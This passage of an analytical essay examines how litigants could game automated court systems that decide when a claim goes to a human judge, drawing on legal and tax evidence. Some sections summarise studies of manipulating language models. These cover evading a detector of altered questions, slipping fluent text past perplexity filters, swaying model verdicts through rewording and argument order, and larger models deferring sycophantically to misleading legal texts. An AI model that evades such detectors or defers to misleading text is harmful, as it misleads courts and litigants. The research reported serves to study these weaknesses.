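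Those figures look excellent, but in each test set half the questions were altered. A court would probably see a much smaller share. Suppose that a court receives 100,000 filings and that 1 percent are gamed. A detector that catches all 1,000 of them and has a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent will also flag up to 2,475 of the 99,000 honest filings. Only 29 percent of the flagged filings were gamed:

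1,000 / (1,000 + 2,475) = 0.29

The result depends heavily on assumptions that no court can yet check.

| Share of filings gamed | False alarms | Gamed filings caught | Honest filings flagged | Gamed share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% | 1,000 | 2,475 | 29% |
| 1% | 4% | 1,000 | 3,960 | 20% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 10,000 | 2,250 | 82% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 50,000 | 1,250 | 98% |

The second row may be closer to what honest litigants with novel cases would face. Zhang and colleagues separately tested the detector on complex but honest questions, the kind that should go to the expensive model, and it classified 96 percent of them correctly. If 1,700 of the honest filings were novel, a 4 percent error rate would flag 68 of them, even though the human tier exists for litigants like these.

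How a court handles flagged filings matters more than the rate itself. Zhang and colleagues' detector blocks whatever it flags, which may be tolerable for a chatbot because the user can ask again. If a court refused to escalate flagged claims, most of the people it punished in the first two rows would be honest. If a clerk instead spent five minutes on each of the 3,475 flagged filings in the first row, the review would take about 290 hours. That is manageable for 100,000 filings, but it puts a person back into the process.

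The perfect detection rate also applies only to attacks that resemble the training examples. When Zhang and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of the detector, roughly 30 percent of the altered questions still got through. At that rate, the detector in the first row of the table would catch only about 700 gamed filings and still raise 2,475 false alarms, so the share of flagged filings that were gamed would fall to 22 percent. An attacker who could see only the detector's scores did not succeed at all, which gives a court a reason to keep the model itself confidential even if it explains its criteria in public.

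### Do legal answers change when only the words do?

None of this shows how software reads a legal dispute. In the closest test, Sadhu and colleagues gave language models the facts of human rights complaints and asked whether a state had violated a particular article of the European Convention. When they reworded the question without changing its meaning, the article or the facts, the verdict changed in 13.8 to 23.3 percent of cases for the five models in this test.

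For comparison, the researchers asked about a different article on the same facts, which changes the legal question. That changed 31.0 to 58.6 percent of verdicts. Rewording therefore had a smaller effect than changing the law at issue, but the effect was far from negligible. The test used about 30 cases per model, so rewording changed between four and seven verdicts for each. The models were also small, at 8 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may be steadier. The researchers also reworded the question put to the model, whereas a litigant controls the account of the facts.

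Language models sometimes change their answers even when the wording of a question stays the same. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) documents this for hard questions drawn from 500 American appeal cases, with each side's best arguments set out at equal strength. Isolating the effect of wording therefore requires comparing answers to a reworded question with answers to the same question asked again. *JudgeSense* (2026) made that comparison for 25 language-model judges on tasks outside law and found that rewording nearly always reduced agreement more than repetition did.

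The choice of model can matter more than either. An American appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, had asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman asked two models the same question ten times each. GPT-4 answered yes eight times and leaned towards yes twice, while Gemini 1.5 leaned towards no all ten times. The question would have looked settled to anyone who consulted only one of the models. If a provider replaced the model behind an escalation rule, the rule's results could change overnight.

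A changed verdict helps a litigant only if it changes in the right direction. The figures from Sadhu and colleagues include verdicts that moved either way, so a reworded claim might lose as easily as win. When drafting costs little, a claimant needs only a small rise in the chance of escalation. Random instability alone does not provide that rise, but it does if the claimant can try several versions in a simulator and file the best one.

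### How far a good advocate can move the software

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested a setting closer to litigation, where two sides argue and a model decides. They chose 15 appeal decisions in which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates. Twenty model set-ups then judged the cases, each receiving the same facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates.

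Each advocate argued both sides of the cases, so if advocacy had no effect on the judge, each would have won about half the time. The stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge model. Against the weakest advocate, the strongest won between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time.

A human judge should also respond to a good argument, so some of this influence is desirable. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate substance from presentation by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. If weaker advocates lost because they had missed the best points, the summary should have narrowed the gap. The gap narrowed slightly in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but never by a statistically significant amount. Substance clearly played some role, since in all eight direct contests the advocate with the real arguments won more often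 than the same model without them. Much of the stronger advocates' advantage still seems to come from how they present their points.

The result also changed in 11 to 58 percent of trials when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and arguments, which has no legal significance. For the large commercial models, the range was 11 to 18 percent. A court could run each claim in both orders and escalate it if the answers differ, but a claimant who wants a judge could then word the claim to make the answers differ.

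A further test in the same study is directly relevant to an escalation rule based only on the claim form. Each model decided a case with no arguments, then decided it again after reading a single argument for the side it had ruled against. The six large commercial set-ups changed their answers in 7 to 19 percent of trials, and the other 14 did so in 29 to 93 percent. Even the strongest models changed their answers more often than a court would like, and the difference suggests that the choice of software matters a great deal when nobody argues the other side. Courts might want a cheap model for high-volume small claims, but it would also be the easiest to persuade.

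Larger models may still be vulnerable to misleading text. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) built 1,127 multiple-choice questions on how one piece of European Union law affects another. They altered the supporting texts, for instance by changing when a rule took effect, and varied the format of the answers. The models were overconfident when the texts misled them, and superficial formatting changed their answers. The larger models deferred more to misleading texts, even though the instructions allowed them to discount anything that looked wrong. Because the altered texts contained false law, the study is evidence about deception more than emphasis. It still suggests that a confidently cited but irrelevant authority could affect how a model classifies a claim, and that the model's stated confidence might not reveal the problem.

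In all of these tests, models answered legal questions, and none had to judge whether a case was novel. That judgment may be easier or harder to sway. The best guess from the evidence is that a one-sided account would often sway a cheap model and occasionally a strong one.

### Odd wording and honest-sounding argument

Filters can catch some manipulated text because it looks strange. A common type measures perplexity, or how unlikely a language model rates a passage, so strings of unrelated words score higher than ordinary sentences. Zhang and colleagues tested such a filter, setting its threshold so that no honest question in their data would trigger it. It caught most garbled additions in one collection of questions, none in another, and practically none of the fluent additions.

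Their trained detector caught fluent additions, but these came from methods it had already seen examples of. A court could train a detector in the same way on stock passages that circulate in online guides, such as a paragraph calling every landlord's app unprecedented. The detector would have much less to recognise in a paragraph written for one case.

Telling whether such a paragraph is misleading is harder than recognising it, because the same words can be honest in one case and misleading in another. Suppose two tenants both write, truthfully, that their landlord priced the damage with an app and that no court has ruled on the practice. One has no other evidence about the carpet, so her case may well depend on the app. The other has the landlord's repair invoice in her inbox and leaves it out. Even software that read both paragraphs perfectly would give them the same score, because neither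 mentions the invoice. To find it, the software would have to ask both tenants for any invoice or wait for the landlord to produce it.

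## Which escalation criteria resist manipulation, and what do they cost honest litigants?

Some routing criteria depend less on what the parties write than a novelty score does, so they may be harder to game. The table compares eight criteria. Its evidence column rates how well research or court experience supports each entry on gaming, and almost all of that support comes from settings other than automated adjudication.

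| Criterion | Who controls the input | How parties have gamed it or could | Evidence | Honest litigants it misplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party's own label | The party who ticks the box | Tick it whenever a judge might help | Good, from the injury portal's uplift requests | Keeps out people who don't know their case is novel |
| Claim value | The claimant | Ask for less or add items to cross a limit | Good, from court rulings and portal data | Keeps small novel claims from a judge, sends large routine ones |
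| Text novelty score | Whoever writes the text | Add or remove unusual material, test versions in a simulator | Moderate, from tests on other tasks | Sends people who write oddly, keeps novel cases in plain words |
| Facts certified by a third party | A registry, doctor or other outsider | Pick a friendly certifier, hold a document back | Moderate, mostly from tax | Keeps out people who can't get the document |
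| Judges' published list of open questions | Judges, but parties influence whether a case matches | Redraft a contract clause to fall just outside the list | Weak, no direct test | Keeps out the first cases on a question not yet listed |
| Random audit | Nobody | Withdraw the claim once it is picked | Moderate, from tax audits | Sends some routine cases, misses most novel ones |
| Request by either party | Each party | Ask in order to delay or to raise the other side's costs | Moderate on numbers, weak on motives | Keeps out people who never reply |
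| Joint request | Both parties together | Refuse consent to keep a case from a judge | Weak, rules but no studies | Keeps out novel cases whose opponent refuses |

Parties can easily change their own labels and wording, so neither is safe as the only criterion. Claim value is harder for people who sue alone to manipulate, because they lose money by claiming less, but it has little to do with novelty. A 900-pound deposit claim may raise a question that no court has answered, while a 90,000-pound unpaid invoice may raise none.

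Some of the best evidence that facts certified by outsiders resist manipulation comes from tax. In a Danish experiment published in 2011, the economist Henrik Kleven and his colleagues worked with the tax authority to audit randomly chosen people from a sample of about 40,000. Taxpayers hid almost none of the income that employers and banks had already reported, but a substantial part of the income that only they reported. A court could likewise rely on a deposit scheme's own records, or read the tenancy agreement to see whether it contains the membership-fee clause, but no outsider can certify that a legal question is open.

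### Asking for a human without giving a reason

If either party can get a judge by asking, nobody needs to misdescribe a case to get one. Germany has run a procedure like this for decades. A creditor who wants a payment order fills in a form with the parties' names, the sum and the basis of the debt. The court does not check whether the debtor owes the money, according to the EU's European e-Justice Portal. The debtor then has two weeks from receiving the order to object, and need not give reasons.

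If the debtor objects, the case goes to a trial court once either side applies, according to the Bundesportal, the German government's service website. If the debtor stays silent, the creditor can get an enforcement order, which has much the same effect as a judgment. If the debtor objects to that order, the case moves to a trial court automatically, but the creditor can keep enforcing it in the meantime.

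The local court in Stuttgart introduced the automated version in October 1982. *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024), a report by Baden-Württemberg's statistical office, gives totals of about 30 million cases and more than 20 million enforcement orders since then, with an average of 42 days from application to enforcement order. Repeat players are the main users. Private citizens filed about 15,000 of the state's roughly 337,000 applications in 2023, or 4 percent.

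The European Union copied the idea for cross-border debts. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1896/2006* (2006), a court checks the application form to see whether the claim appears to be founded, and may use software to do so. The claimant declares that the information is true to the best of their knowledge. The order must warn the defendant that the court has not verified the claim, and it comes with an objection form. Article 16 gives the defendant 30 days to send the form, "without having to specify the reasons". If the defendant objects, the case continues under ordinary procedure unless the claimant has asked for it to end.

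The right to object removes the defendant's reason to misdescribe the case, but claimants can still manipulate the entry conditions. The procedure covers only cross-border cases, and the European Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation (EC) 1896/2006* (2015) describes companies that artificially created a cross-border case, for example by assigning a domestic claim to a foreign company.

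### How many people object?

The European Commission's report includes figures on objections from several countries. The rates below are the number of objections divided by the number of orders courts issued, so they can differ slightly from the Commission's percentages.

| Country and year | Orders issued | Objections | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 2012 | 4,092 | 175 | 4% |
| Austria, 2013 | 2,074 | 212 | 10% |
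| Finland, 2013 | about 400 | 52 | 13% |
| Germany, 2012 | about 3,700 | 633 | 17% |
| Ireland, 2012 | 134 | 51 | 38% |
| Netherlands, around 2012 | 194 | 80 | 41% |

Greece reported that defendants opposed more than 50 percent of orders. For Austria, the Commission's text cites only a 4 percent opposition rate, but a year later that rate had more than doubled, while the number of orders had halved. Countries that use the procedure a lot tend to have lower opposition rates, possibly because most of their cases come from bulk creditors with undisputed invoices, though the figures don't show who applied.

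Germany's domestic procedure is far larger, but the national court statistics, Destatis' *Rechtspflege Zivilgerichte 2020* (2021), record its cases but not objections. Two other figures set rough limits. In Stuttgart about two thirds of cases ended in an enforcement order, so first-stage objections can't have stopped much more than a third, and that third also includes cases in which the debtor paid or the creditor gave up. Nationally, courts received 4,447,453 payment-order cases in 2020, and the local courts received 852,907 new civil suits of all kinds. Even if every suit had begun as a payment order, the suits would equal only 19 percent of the payment-order cases. This comparison leaves out larger disputes, which go to the regional courts.

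In Rhineland-Palatinate the equivalent figure for 2023 was 8 percent. The Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz's *Übersicht über ausgewählte Geschäfte in der Justiz im Jahr 2023* (2024) lists 34,459 suits and 434,387 payment-order cases. But the state also processes Saarland's payment orders, and many of the suits that follow go to courts elsewhere.

### Would too many people ask for a judge?

Critics of a generous right to a human can reply that it defeats the purpose of automation, because anyone who expects to lose will use it. The objection rates allow a rough test. Suppose that an automated decision costs 10 pounds and a judge's decision 300. If every claim starts with the software and a share *q* then moves to a judge, the average cost per claim is

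10 + 300 × *q*

That comes to 22 pounds at Austria's 4 percent, 61 pounds at Germany's 17 percent, and 160 pounds at 50 percent, which is still little more than half the cost of sending every claim to a judge. The system would lose money only if more than about 97 percent of claims moved to a judge.

But people may file more claims when filing is cheap. If a court's claims rose from 10,000 to 20,000 and half went to a judge, judges would still hear 10,000 cases. The number of payment-order cases does change a good deal. JM NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (2026), a table from North Rhine-Westphalia's justice ministry, shows a rise from about 1.27 million in 2021 to 1.80 million in 2025. There were 1.62 million in 2014, however, so the recent rise partly reverses an earlier fall.

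Payment orders are also a favourable test. The Bundesportal advises creditors who expect an objection to sue directly, because the payment order would be an unnecessary detour. Creditors therefore tend to keep disputed debts out, which lowers the objection rate. An automated adjudicator that decided disputes would receive the cases these creditors take directly to court. In a contested deposit claim, for example, at least one side may prefer a judge.

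The timing of the request matters too, because a party who can ask after seeing the software's decision can accept a win and request a judge only after a loss. Payment orders avoid much of this problem because the software's first order doesn't weigh the two sides' arguments, so the defendant learns nothing from it about who would win.

### Do people object to gain time?

When litigants can object without giving reasons, courts have no record of why they objected, so court data can't show how many objections are tactical. The Commission reported no general problems with objections, but it did not study litigants' motives.

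In *Widerspruch gegen einen gerichtlichen Mahnbescheid*, the lawyer Hollweck (2014) sells a 68-page guide for 9.99 euros that promises step-by-step help in resisting a payment order without ending up with a bad credit entry or an enforceable debt. Many of its readers may have a good defence, so the guide doesn't show that objecting for delay is common. Researchers could better estimate how common it is by following a sample of opposed orders and counting how many debtors paid in full, or lost without contesting anything, soon after the case reached a trial court.

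The cost of losing limits the temptation to object just to delay payment. At 6 percent interest, nine months of delay adds 90 euros to a 2,000-euro debt. A German debtor who loses normally also pays the court fees and the creditor's lawyer, which can come to several hundred euros. Delay may still appeal to a debtor who can't borrow elsewhere. It may also save the debtor money if the creditor gives up to avoid the further court fee for continuing after an objection.

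Large groups can also use requests for a human tactically. *Forced Robot Arbitration* (Horton, 2024) describes "mass arbitrations", in which thousands of consumers or workers bring separate claims against a company that has to pay the arbitrator's fees in each. If 5,000 customers of one company asked for a human, and the company had to pay 500 pounds each time, the requests would cost it 2.5 million pounds before anyone had decided a claim. Some of those claims would be strong, and the company may have written the arbitration clause to discourage them. A human could still decide a few representative claims first, while the others waited.

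### What about people who never reply?

A right to object protects only those who use it, and most defendants in the American debt suits did not even answer.

European courts have dealt with this problem in consumer cases. In a 2012 ruling on a Spanish bank loan, *Banco Español de Crédito*, the EU's Court of Justice held that national law may not stop a judge from examining whether an interest term is unfair merely because the consumer has not objected, if the judge already has the necessary information. The European Commission's report also cites an earlier ruling that courts need not make up for a consumer's "total inertia". In 2019, the Court decided in *Bondora* that a judge handling a European payment order may ask the creditor for the contract terms to check them. That matters because the application does not have to include any documents.

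This check does not depend on either party's description of the case, but somebody must carry it out. Engstrom and colleagues report that the Los Angeles Superior Court is adding AI to its review of default judgments, in which staff attorneys check whether the claimant is entitled to win. Software could help by checking these files for missing papers or for contract clauses that appear in no decided case, although the claimant would still choose which papers to submit.

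Germany once required its courts to check that a payment claim made legal sense as stated, but later dropped the requirement. A Deutscher Bundestag report examined whether this change called for a new criminal offence to protect defendants. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that obtaining an automated order for an invented debt can be computer fraud. That ruling deters outright lies, but it would not affect the letting company, whose claim rests on a real clause in the contract.

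### How random audits catch hidden novelty

An audit can find an unusual case that both the software and the opponent missed. The court picks some automated decisions at random, so neither party can influence which ones are picked by choosing different words. A person then reads each file, asks both sides for anything missing and checks whether the case should have gone to a judge.

The deterrent depends on the audit rate and the penalty together. Let *G* be what a party gains by keeping a case with the software, *a* the audit rate, *d* the chance that an auditor spots the hidden issue, and *P* the penalty. A party that the auditor catches loses the gain and pays the penalty. Hiding the issue therefore stops paying when

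*a* × *d* × *P* ≥ (1 − *a* × *d*) × *G*

At the odds used earlier for the membership-fee clause, keeping one 900-pound claim with the software is worth *G* = 0.20 × 900 = 180 pounds to the letting company. If auditors spot 80 percent of hidden issues, the smallest penalty that deters the company is as follows.

| Audit rate | Chance of being caught | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | £22,320 |
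| 5% | 4% | £4,320 |
| 20% | 16% | £945 |
| 50% | 40% | £270 |

Random audits are a weak deterrent for a one-off claim, because a court would be very unlikely to impose a 22,320-pound penalty over a 900-pound claim, and auditing half of all claims would use up much of the saving from automation.

They work much better against a repeat player. If the company files 1,000 claims under the clause and the court audits 1 percent, the chance that an auditor spots the clause at least once is

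1 − (1 − 0.008)¹⁰⁰⁰

or more than 99.9 percent. The company needs no fine to make hiding unattractive, because one audited claim can bring the clause before a judge. The court must forbid withdrawal once it has picked a claim, however. Otherwise the company could drop the ten or so claims that the auditors picked, give up 9,000 pounds, and keep a clause that earns 100,000 pounds a year.

Fines would also fall on some honest people. Suppose a court decides 10,000 claims, 170 of which are novel but look routine, and audits 5 percent of all claims. The auditors would open 500 files, of which 8 or 9 would be novel, and spot about 7 of those. If they wrongly found a hidden issue in just 1 percent of the other files, they would accuse about 5 more litigants, so roughly two in five of those accused would have had an ordinary case. Some of the rest would be tenants who didn't know their case was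 new. It seems fairer to send such cases to a judge without a penalty, and to fine parties only if the court can show they knew what they were leaving out.

The Danish tax experiment supports the idea that audits change behaviour. After the audits, the tax authority sent some taxpayers letters threatening another audit, and those people reported more of the income that no third party could verify. Litigants may react differently, because taxpayers file every year while most tenants sue at most once.

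Audits would also help courts and researchers estimate how common hidden novel cases are, which they currently can't do. Finding seven in 500 audited files would suggest a rate of about 1.4 percent, with a plausible range from roughly 0.6 to 3 percent. A court could use that estimate to decide whether it needed more audits.

### A list of open questions

Judges could publish a list of the legal questions they want to hear, such as whether a landlord may charge for damage based on an app's estimate. The software would then check whether the answer to a listed question could change the result. American appeals courts similarly consider the "dispositive" issue when deciding whether to hear oral argument.

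A list also avoids sending thousands of identical cases to judges, as a strict novelty rule would have done with the mixed injury claims in England. The court could take the first few suitable cases and let the other claimants choose between waiting for the ruling and getting a quick provisional decision, which the court would correct afterward.

The weak point is how a question gets onto the list. The first tenant to meet a new clause has a novel case that the list does not yet cover. Random audits could supply entries, as could tenants' advice charities, which see many cases and have no reason to hide an unsettled question. A company might then reword its clause slightly so that it no longer matched the entry, so judges would need to write entries that describe the legal issue instead of the exact clause.

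Repeat players can also settle a case to avoid a ruling. Since October 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice has been able to partly counter this by designating a pending appeal as a lead case and publishing its view of the legal questions even if the parties settle or withdraw. Under a similar power, a judge could rule on the membership-fee clause after the company had settled with the tenant.

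### Letting someone correct the route

No criterion will sort every case correctly, so a court can add a way to correct mistakes, most obviously by asking the opponent. As in Strasbourg, the opponent could argue against how the case is routed but not block it.

A judge should also be able to send a case back to the software. Suppose a judge's decision is worth an extra 1,000 pounds to a claimant seeking 10,000. If judges return four out of five routine cases after a short review, overstating her case's novelty gains her an average of only 200 pounds. A 200-pound escalation fee then removes the gain, provided that she pays it even if the judge returns the case. However, reviewing 2,500 routine cases a year for ten minutes each would take judges more than 400 hours.

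Moving cases from the software to a human judge matters when a party has understated how novel the case is. The landlord may admit halfway through that he relied on an app, or the software may find no similar precedent when it tries to write its reasons. Either event could reopen the choice of route, but a party's change of mind after seeing a draft decision should not.

### Do fees deter honest litigants?

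A flat escalation fee keeps out honest people with small claims, as the 700-pound example showed. A refundable fee is better at separating novel cases from routine ones, because people with novel cases are more likely to get their money back. Suppose the court charges 1,150 pounds and returns it if the judge agrees that the case is novel. The routine claimant has a 10 percent chance of a refund, so she expects to lose 1,035 pounds to gain 1,000, and stays with the software. An honest claimant with a 90 percent chance of a refund, whose case is worth 600 pounds more before a judge, expects to lose only 115 pounds, so he escalates.

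A litigant with a novel case still has to find 1,150 pounds for a claim worth 2,000. If judges recognised only half of the novel cases, her expected loss would rise to 575 pounds, leaving her almost no gain. Such a fee therefore needs both judges who can reliably tell which cases are novel and an exemption for people on low incomes.

In July 2013, the government introduced fees for employment tribunal claims in England and Scotland, hoping to discourage weak claims. Someone who took a claim to a hearing had to pay up to 1,200 pounds in total, though the tribunal could order the employer to reimburse a claimant who won, and people on low incomes could apply for help. In *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the UK Supreme Court found that claims had fallen by about two thirds or more over the long term, and struck down the fees as an unlawful barrier to justice. A smaller proportion of claims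 succeeded after the fees than before. Compulsory contact with a conciliation service, introduced in 2014, also affected the figures, but the fees seem to have deterred strong claims at least as much as weak ones.

The tribunals can still require a deposit for a particular argument. If a judge thinks the argument has little reasonable prospect of success, the judge can make the party pay up to 1,000 pounds to continue with it, after considering what that party can afford. A party who wins on the point gets the deposit back. The deposit is harder on weak cases than a flat fee because a judge has looked at the argument first.

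Making the loser pay the winner's lawyer worked better in one American study. Florida applied that rule to medical malpractice suits from 1980 to 1985. The economists Edward Snyder and James Hughes found that plaintiffs dropped more claims under it, and that those who went to trial won more often and received larger awards, as one would expect if the weaker cases had been dropped. But malpractice plaintiffs usually had lawyers who could assess the odds. Someone with a 900-pound deposit claim and no lawyer can't judge the risk as well, and might abandon a good case for fear of a bill larger than the deposit.

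### Can courts punish frivolous arguments?

In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge penalise a lawyer or party for a baseless filing. Whoever signs the document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that it is not meant to harass or delay, that evidence supports or is likely to support its factual claims, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing it or establishing new law.

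That last clause protects honest litigants with novel cases, but it also protects most people who overstate novelty. The tenant's argument about the app, for example, is respectable even if the invoice decides her case. Rule 11 would still apply if she denied having the invoice.

The opponent must also give 21 days' notice before asking the court for a penalty, and a party who withdraws the filing within that time avoids the penalty. An escalation rule with the same safeguard would let a claimant try a weak novelty argument and drop it only if the opponent complained.

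From 1983 to 1993, a stricter rule required federal judges to impose a penalty whenever they found a violation. Civil rights lawyers complained that it discouraged them from asking courts to develop the law. A study led by the legal scholar Stephen Burbank found that federal judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware granted sanctions requests far more often against civil rights plaintiffs than against other plaintiffs. This suggests that penalties for weak legal arguments fall heavily on a field where plaintiffs often ask for new law. It doesn't prove that judges punished good-faith arguments, because some of those plaintiffs may have had hopeless cases. The 1993 amendments made penalties optional and added the 21-day period.

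### When does the law require a human?

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision without showing that the case is novel.

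The Article 22 right belongs to individuals, so the tenant has it and the letting company does not. The right also depends on what "solely" means. In the *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a company that calculates credit scores can itself be making an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, Article 22 might still apply when a human arbitrator signs the decision, if the arbitrator nearly always accepts the software's draft. No court appears to have decided that question for arbitration.

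The United Kingdom has loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most significant automated decisions but sets tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health records. The person affected must still be able to get human intervention and contest the result.

The EU's AI Act classifies software as high-risk if judges use it to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a specific case. Similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, are also high-risk. The preamble adds that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity", though a preamble does not bind courts as the articles do. Providers of high-risk software must manage its risks, test its accuracy and robustness, keep technical documents and design it so that people can oversee it. Courts that use it must assign that oversight to trained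 people with the authority to override the software.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). It is less clear whether software that only sorts cases is high-risk. The Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks, but deciding whether existing law settles a dispute involves interpreting the law, so a provider that called this clerical would be taking a legal risk.

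American law has no general equivalent of Article 22. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 obliges courts to enforce agreements to settle a dispute "by arbitration". Horton argues that Congress understood the word to mean a decision by a person, so the Act does not oblige courts to enforce a contract that sends disputes to software alone. On that reading, each state could decide whether to allow such contracts, and consumers with the same contract might be able to insist on a human arbitrator in some states but not in others.
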